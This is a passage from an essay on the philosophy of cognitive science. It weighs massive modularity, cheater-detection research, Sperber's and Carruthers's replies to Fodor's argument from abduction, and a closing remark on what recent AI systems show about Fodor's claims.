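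The enzyme model solves the problem for triangles and squares. A module that responds to three-cornered outlines needs no separate mechanism to sort its inputs, just as lactase needs none, because milk sugar already has the shape that lactase responds to. For the model to work for cheating, the representations in the pool must already have some form that marks them as belonging to an exchange.

According to Cosmides and Tooby, their system for social contracts takes inputs in the form of representations such as "benefit to agent x" and "requirement". The more cues a situation contains that fit the pattern of a contract, the more active the system becomes. They say Beaman's requirement wording raised performance only slightly on the vowel rule because it supplied a requirement but no benefit. If people interpret eating cassava root as a benefit, that label is one the system can use. If cassava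 were a poison, they would label eating it as a cost, and the same sentence would no longer express a contract.

The cues also weaken Collins's point about getting away with cheating, because they only need to reveal that an exchange is taking place, not that someone is cheating in it. Offers and promises are usually easy to recognise, but finding out afterwards who has kept to them is hard. A system that starts looking for cheaters when it encounters an offer could still miss most cheaters.

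But something has to attach the labels. Cosmides's students knew only from the story that cassava root was a benefit. In the drinking problem, beer counts as a benefit for a 16-year-old partly because people know how their society treats alcohol. Specialised systems may supply some of the labels. Hunger could mark food as a benefit, and Collins suggests that seeing a face could lead people to assume that its owner has beliefs and desires. No comparable system seems likely to mark a pension, a place at Dover High or the use of a motorboat as a benefit. People recognise these as benefits because they understand pensions, schools and boats, and the knowledge they might need has no obvious limit. Collins thinks that cues might solve the problem for some modules, but doubts that they could for a cheater detector.

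Barrett's model therefore solves the routing problem but not the labelling problem, and detecting cheating is mostly a matter of labelling. Here Fodor's argument succeeds against the view that every part of the mind is narrowly specialised. It doesn't refute social contract theory, because a specialised system could take over once more general processes have interpreted the situation. Cosmides and Tooby can accept that arrangement, since they grant that people have some general procedures. Sperber, who thinks that the mind is entirely modular, would have to show that many modules can together do the interpreting.

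### Modules as adaptations

Sperber had another answer to the charge of triviality. He suggested counting a mechanism as a module only if it is plausibly a distinct adaptation with its own evolutionary history. Under this criterion, a psychologist could not make something a module just by drawing it as a separate box in a diagram of the mind.

Sperber put the requirement more broadly in *Modularity and Relevance* (2005), where he says that a module must be a real biological component, distinguishable in the brain and with its own history of development. It need not itself be an adaptation, because some modules produce others. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a module for reading, but learning to read makes part of the visual system specialise in recognising words.

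Sperber uses rats to illustrate how to count modules. Rats learn to avoid a food after it seems to have made them sick. A rat that avoids three foods may have one module with three entries in its database, or one learning module that has produced three smaller ones. Sperber thinks experiments could decide between these possibilities. If each new aversion takes over new brain tissue, and damage can remove one aversion but leave the others, the rat probably has three smaller modules. The corresponding evidence for a cheater-detection module is R.M.'s brain damage.

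It is also difficult to say which adaptations are distinct. Villena describes this "grain problem", which the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths raised in 1999. Choosing a mate looks like a single problem that evolution might have solved, but one can divide it into smaller problems and divide those again. Similarly, detecting cheaters may have been a distinct problem for our ancestors or part of the larger problem of working out what other people intended.

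Fodor rejected the evolutionary criterion. He doubted, with some reason, that we need evolutionary history even to say what the heart is for. More than two centuries before Darwin explained natural selection, William Harvey showed that the heart circulates the blood. Fodor also denied that the complexity of the human mind proves that selection built it. Our brains are much like those of apes, but our minds are very different, so a small change in the brain may have caused a large change in the mind. Because nobody knows how the structure of the brain determines the structure of thought, Fodor concluded that we cannot rule out that human cognition appeared in a few steps, without a long series of improvements.

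This argument is weak when applied to a mechanism as specialized as cheater detection. A small change in the brain might well make an animal more intelligent in general. It is much less likely to produce by chance a mechanism that ignores innocent mistakes, follows an exchange from either side and picks out people who took what they hadn't earned. If people do have such a mechanism, selection is the best available explanation for how well it fits its task.

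Fodor accepted that, for most modules, natural selection explains why their innate information about the world is correct. He made an exception for language. A child's innate assumptions about grammar will fit the language spoken around it as long as the adults were born with the same assumptions, so the match needs no further explanation. But this explains only why children and adults agree, not why people have a language system at all or why it is so useful.

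But Fodor was right that even a mind shaped by selection need not be massively modular, so Sperber's criterion can't establish massive modularity by itself. Researchers have to identify the mechanisms one at a time.

### Whether to keep the word

Carruthers thinks we shouldn't settle the meaning of "module" in advance, because scientists usually come to understand a term properly through research. Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development*, similarly objects to deciding by definition whether modules are encapsulated. He points out that Fodor believed modules were a natural kind, like a chemical element or a species, whose nature researchers could discover. Leaving the meaning to research is sensible as long as everyone uses the word for the same thing. But Fodor was trying to explain why illusions persist, while Barrett and Kurzban want to know what each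 part of the mind evolved to do. Research on one of these questions won't correct a definition designed for the other.

The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz concluded in 2022 that evolutionary psychologists should abandon modularity. Villena doesn't think that the whole dispute comes from imprecise definitions. He finds the theoretical arguments for massive modularity inadequate, and recommends it as a heuristic for finding hypotheses worth testing rather than as a description of the mind. Researchers begin with a problem that our ancestors probably faced, propose a mechanism that could have evolved to solve it, and derive a prediction that would otherwise seem unlikely. For example, if anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment, people should be less angry with someone who harmed them when that person gained a lot by it. Villena reports that this prediction succeeded.

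The method can also produce hypotheses that contradict each other. Some evolutionary psychologists have proposed that homicide is an adaptation, and others that it is a by-product of adaptations for other things. Choosing between them requires testing further predictions. Similarly, one might propose a mechanism for detecting cheaters or one for detecting any breach of a requirement. Villena cites Cosmides's reversed contracts as an attempt to distinguish the two. He adds that when such a prediction succeeds, it supports the particular hypothesis and not massive modularity. So even proof that people have a cheater detector would leave open how much of the mind is modular.

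## Can specialised mechanisms draw on everything a person knows?

Fodor's main argument against a wholly modular mind is that such a mind could not perform abduction, reasoning in which nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke calls this perhaps the central reason Fodor found Cosmides and Tooby's evolutionary psychology deficient.

### The argument from abduction

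Fodor had described reasoning in this way in 1983, and he built a longer argument on it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In science and in everyday reasoning, any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other.
2. People prefer explanations that are simple and that let them keep most of what they already believe (conservatism). Both simplicity and conservatism depend on the whole body of a person's beliefs.
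3. Computation in the classical sense responds only to local features of a representation, meaning its parts and their arrangement.
4. An encapsulated module has even less to go on, because it can't consult most of what the person believes.
5. So neither classical computation nor a collection of encapsulated modules can explain how people find good explanations.

The idea of computation in premise 3 comes from a theory that Fodor had defended for decades and traced to the mathematician Alan Turing. According to this theory, thinking consists of operations on mental representations that are much like sentences, and the operations depend only on how those representations are built. Wilson quotes Fodor's comparison with the spelling of a word, which you can check without looking at anything outside the word.

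Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The thought has the same structure either way, so Fodor argued that its structure can't determine how much it complicates a plan. The mind could get around this by treating all its beliefs as one enormous representation, which would include the conflict between sailing and calm weather. But then it might have to process everything it knew to draw a single conclusion, which Fodor thought implausible.

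Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, find a mistake in this reasoning. Fodor wrongly assumed that if a thought's structure determined how much it complicates a plan, it would complicate every plan by the same amount. A gram of matter has the same mass everywhere, but adding it to the Moon makes almost no difference, while adding it to a star on the brink of collapse could make an enormous one. Fodor noted that "John loves Mary" always adds three words to a text, though whether the total is then odd or even depends on the rest of the text. He denied that thoughts work like this, but his sailing example suggests that they can. "No wind" conflicts with a plan that contains "sail" but not with one that contains "drive", and a program could discover this by comparing the two representations part by part.

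Explaining how the right representations come together is much harder. Ludwig and Schneider call this the relevance problem, and treat it as an empirical puzzle rather than a proof that computation must fail. The puzzle is still large, because someone with only 10,000 beliefs has almost 50 million pairs of beliefs and over 160 billion groups of three, and any of these might support a conclusion that no single belief supports. A mind that checked them all would never finish in time to act.

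Fodor conceded that modules would make the search much smaller, because each would consult only its own limited stock of information. In a passage that Sperber quotes, he wrote that if massive modularity were true, we could solve the deep problems of the computational theory, "or at least contrive to deny them center stage pro tem". But he thought massive modularity was plainly false. When a neighbour falls ill and doesn't mow the lawn as promised, people connect what they know about hospitals with what they know about lawns. Encapsulated modules apparently could not do this, and something less specialised would have to supply their inputs. Fodor concluded that nobody understood how the central part of the mind works, and he didn't expect anyone to find out soon.

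In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers agrees with Fodor that a computational mind would need to be modular to work fast enough. Fodor was confident that thought is not modular, so he inferred that we have no adequate computational theory of it. Carruthers instead infers that thought must be modular, because he thinks computation is our best hope of explaining how a brain can think at all. To make this convincing, he and other defenders of massive modularity have to explain how modules could do what Fodor thought they couldn't.

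### Modules that compete

Sperber replies that relevant information can reach the right module without anything in the mind having to search for it. He denies that modules have to run automatically whenever they receive a suitable input, as Fodor's do. He agrees that a mind full of Fodor's modules would be hopeless, because it would have far too much to compute and would treat each input the same way whatever the situation.

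Sperber argues that even a perceptual process needs more than a suitable input to run to its end. He would recognise his Paris dentist at once if they met in Paris, but if the dentist came to a lecture in London, Sperber might look over the audience several times before noticing him in the second row. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), about half of the people monitoring a basketball game on a screen failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who stopped among the players, in full view, and thumped their chest. Sperber thinks a perceptual process also needs energy, for which other processes compete.

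A frog can manage with a fixed order of priority that always puts escaping a predator before catching a fly. People have far more modules with something to do at any moment, so the order has to change with the situation. Sperber thinks that energy tends to go where the expected relevance is greatest. In the technical sense he developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson, a piece of information is relevant if combining it with what you already have in mind leads to conclusions that you couldn't reach from either alone. It is more relevant the more it changes what you know and the less effort it takes to process. "You have flu" is more relevant to a patient than "You are ill", because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than a statement that the name of the disease consists of the sixth, twelfth and twenty-first letters of the alphabet, which has the same consequences but takes longer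 to work out.

If the mind had to calculate the relevance of everything before deciding what to process, Fodor's problem would return. Sperber suggests that it doesn't calculate relevance. Instead, patterns of activity in the brain might reflect how much effort a process is taking and how much it is achieving, and direct energy towards the processes that are doing well or improving. The body similarly adjusts blood flow to the muscles during exercise by chemical means, without any mental estimate of how much energy each movement will need.

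In Sperber's main example, a person wakes up and sees that the street is wet. Normally this person would apply modus ponens to "If the street is wet, it has been raining" and "The street is wet", and conclude that it has been raining. But cleaners wash the street on the first of every month, and today is the first. If the person remembers this, they will stop relying on the general rule about wet streets and so won't draw the conclusion.

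The fact about the cleaners concerns both the street and the first of the month, so it becomes more prominent when the wet street and the date are both active in the person's mind. No higher-level process has to search for it. A module that can use the fact is then more likely to get the energy it needs. Each module still does something simple and local, but the person as a whole takes account of the circumstances.

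Fodor had not considered whether competition between modules could make the whole system sensitive to context, and this is a real gap in his argument. But remembering the cleaners only stops you from concluding that it rained. If the roofs are wet too, rain is again the better explanation, because it explains both the roofs and the street, while the cleaners explain only the street. Sperber describes how relevant facts might come to mind, but not how people weigh rival explanations once they have the facts.

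The example is also easy because the belief about the cleaners mentions things the person is already thinking about. If the real cause is a burst pipe, the useful clue might be a neighbour's complaint yesterday about low water pressure, which has no obvious connection with streets or dates.

Sperber cites experiments in which changing the context led people either to draw logical conclusions from a set of statements or to say that nothing followed from them. These support the idea that relevance affects which inferences people make, but they don't show that modules compete for energy. He calls his own account "vague and speculative" and says that it needs formal models and more evidence, so for now it describes only a possible mechanism. The account also partly agrees with Fodor's argument, because if physical competition makes thought sensitive to context, then computation alone does not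 explain that sensitivity.

### Quick searches and inner speech

Carruthers divides the problem into smaller ones: how people combine ideas about different subjects, come up with new ideas, and decide which to believe.

Carruthers thinks that language combines the outputs of separate modules. Suppose one system produces a sentence that places a toy in a corner to the right of a long wall, and another produces "The toy is by the blue wall". Both sentences mention the toy and a wall, so the language system can merge them by adding "blue" to the description of the long wall. The person then says the new sentence silently and hears it in imagination. The parts of the mind used to understand speech pass it to the modules, which draw further conclusions from it, and the cycle can begin again. Carruthers cites brain studies showing that areas for producing and for understanding speech are both active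 during inner speech. These findings make the cycle plausible, but they don't show that it combines the outputs of separate modules.

New ideas could come from a system that makes up sentences, guided by similarities and past associations. A child who notices that a banana is shaped like a telephone might think "The banana is a telephone", remember that people use telephones to call grandma, and start a pretend conversation. Adults may use the same ability when they try out a solution to a problem.

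Carruthers explains how people decide what to believe by looking at how they respond to what others tell them. Even very young children reject the statement that cats bark, though they will play along with it in a story. Comparing each new statement with everything one believes would take far too long, so Carruthers proposes a quick search. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous could call up beliefs about buffaloes and beliefs about harmless things, and look for a direct conflict. Meanwhile, modules would draw conclusions from the statement that would suggest further searches. His wide-scope modules rely on the same kind of search, which stops early.

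People could then apply the same tests to sentences they make up themselves. Carruthers adds a rule to believe the simplest and most informative sentence, which he bases on Sperber and Wilson's work on relevance. He argues that this rule and a check for consistency would provide the main elements of inference to the best explanation.

Quick search is the most convincing part of this proposal, because we can see how a limited system would carry it out. The rule about simplicity is less convincing. "Someone hosed down the street" is as easy to understand as "It rained", but if the roofs are also wet, anyone who believes the street was hosed down needs a second explanation for them. Fodor's argument concerns the simplicity of the whole set of beliefs, and the effort of processing one sentence is a poor guide to that. Carruthers says he is offering only a sketch, and that a full solution would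 require a worked-out computational model of the human mind.

Quick search also fits a mind that isn't massively modular. Mata (2004), in *How the Central System Works?*, proposes that Fodor's central system could rely on fast, simple rules of thumb. If such rules keep reasoning manageable without encapsulation, thought doesn't have to be modular to be fast, and Carruthers loses what he considers the only argument for massive modularity as such.

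### Pinker's objections and Fodor's answer

Fodor had rejected rules of thumb as a solution because choosing the right one can be as difficult as the original problem. Suppose you can't decide whether to invest in potato futures, so you adopt the rule of following Jones's advice. You now have to decide how far to trust Jones, and that may depend on as many other beliefs as the decision about potatoes did.

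In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Pinker replies that this would matter only if people made such decisions reliably, and they don't. They copy other people or take the advice of a brother-in-law or a confident salesman, and they often lose money. This is what we would expect if people used rules of thumb without first working out which was best.

Pinker makes a similar complaint about Fodor's use of science. If physicists revised their account of radioactive decay, the dates of cave paintings might change, which could change ideas about how old art is and even what counts as art. Science does uncover connections like this, but it takes thousands of people many years, with the help of instruments, journals and critics, while one person has a few seconds and may never see the connection. Fodor had briefly considered this objection in 2000 and answered that the structure of human thought surely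 didn't change radically a few centuries ago. Pinker replies that this answer misses the point, because the relevant difference is between one person's mind and the institution of science.

Pinker is right that Fodor set the standard too high, but lowering it makes the problem easier without removing it. Carruthers makes the same complaint about science and also says that the problem remains. Individual scientists still have to think of the hypotheses that others test, and people with no scientific training can work out why a street is wet or why a neighbour broke a promise.

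Pinker's other main objection is that Fodor had too narrow an idea of computation. Fodor often wrote as if the computational theory claimed that the mind resembles a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. Turing devised it for a mathematical proof, and Pinker says nobody has seriously proposed it as a model of how the mind is organised. Fodor sometimes used a looser definition, which counts any process that depends on the structure of representations as computation, but Pinker thinks Fodor's case against computation is then much weaker.

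Pinker's alternative is a constraint satisfaction network. His example uses a Necker cube, a line drawing that you can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Each unit in the network stands for one interpretation of a small part of the drawing, such as one corner being closer than another. Units strengthen each other when their interpretations are consistent and weaken each other when they conflict. The network settles on a single consistent cube, although no unit has access to the whole drawing.

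Unlike Sperber's account, this is a definite mechanism, and it shows that local interactions can produce a coherent overall result. But the designers of such a small network can decide in advance which interpretations support each other. In a network containing everything a person believes, something would have to set up useful connections between water pressure and wet streets, and between hospitals and lawns. Pinker suggests that these could come from innate structure, experience or deduction, and that dividing knowledge into areas such as objects, living things and minds would rule out many useless lines of thought. That is a reasonable research direction, but he doesn't describe a network that reasons about everyday life this way, and he declines to defend the models then available against their many shortcomings.

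In his 2005 reply to Pinker, Fodor described the book as "a diagnosis of a pattern of failures". This suggests an argument from experience, in which computational theories of general reasoning have kept failing and the global character of reasoning explains why. Ludwig and Schneider quote the description but read the central argument about simplicity as an attempt to prove that such theories can't succeed. Fodor's description makes his position easier to defend, because a pattern of failures can be real even if his argument about simplicity contains a mistake. But later successes could then count against him, and he needed to show that the failures had occurred.

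### Fodor's appeal to artificial intelligence

In the introduction to *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor wrote that forty or fifty years of research had shown that computational models offer "vanishingly little insight" into some higher mental processes. That research included artificial intelligence, although he remarked that its practitioners generally regarded it as engineering, not science. He particularly emphasised the frame problem, which in AI is usually the problem of how a machine can find the relevant facts without checking everything in its memory.

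This evidence was thin even in 2000. Wilson allows that Fodor's pessimism about AI may have been justified, but objects that Fodor discussed no real examples of modelling or engineering. Wilson mentions Paul Thagard's programs, which use approximate methods to look for the most coherent set of beliefs, and systems that combine causal reasoning with probability. These don't guarantee the best answer, but Wilson sees no evidence that people always find it either. Such programs show that computers could do some abduction within limited areas, but not that they could draw on everything a person knows.

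As of December 2026, AI systems can answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks that require working out what is relevant, so Fodor's argument can no longer draw support from a general failure of AI. But these systems are trained neural networks, while his claim was about classical computation, in which rules operate on sentence-like representations. Their success shows that a machine can do much of what he found mysterious, but not that classical rules could do it or that human minds do it with evolved modules.
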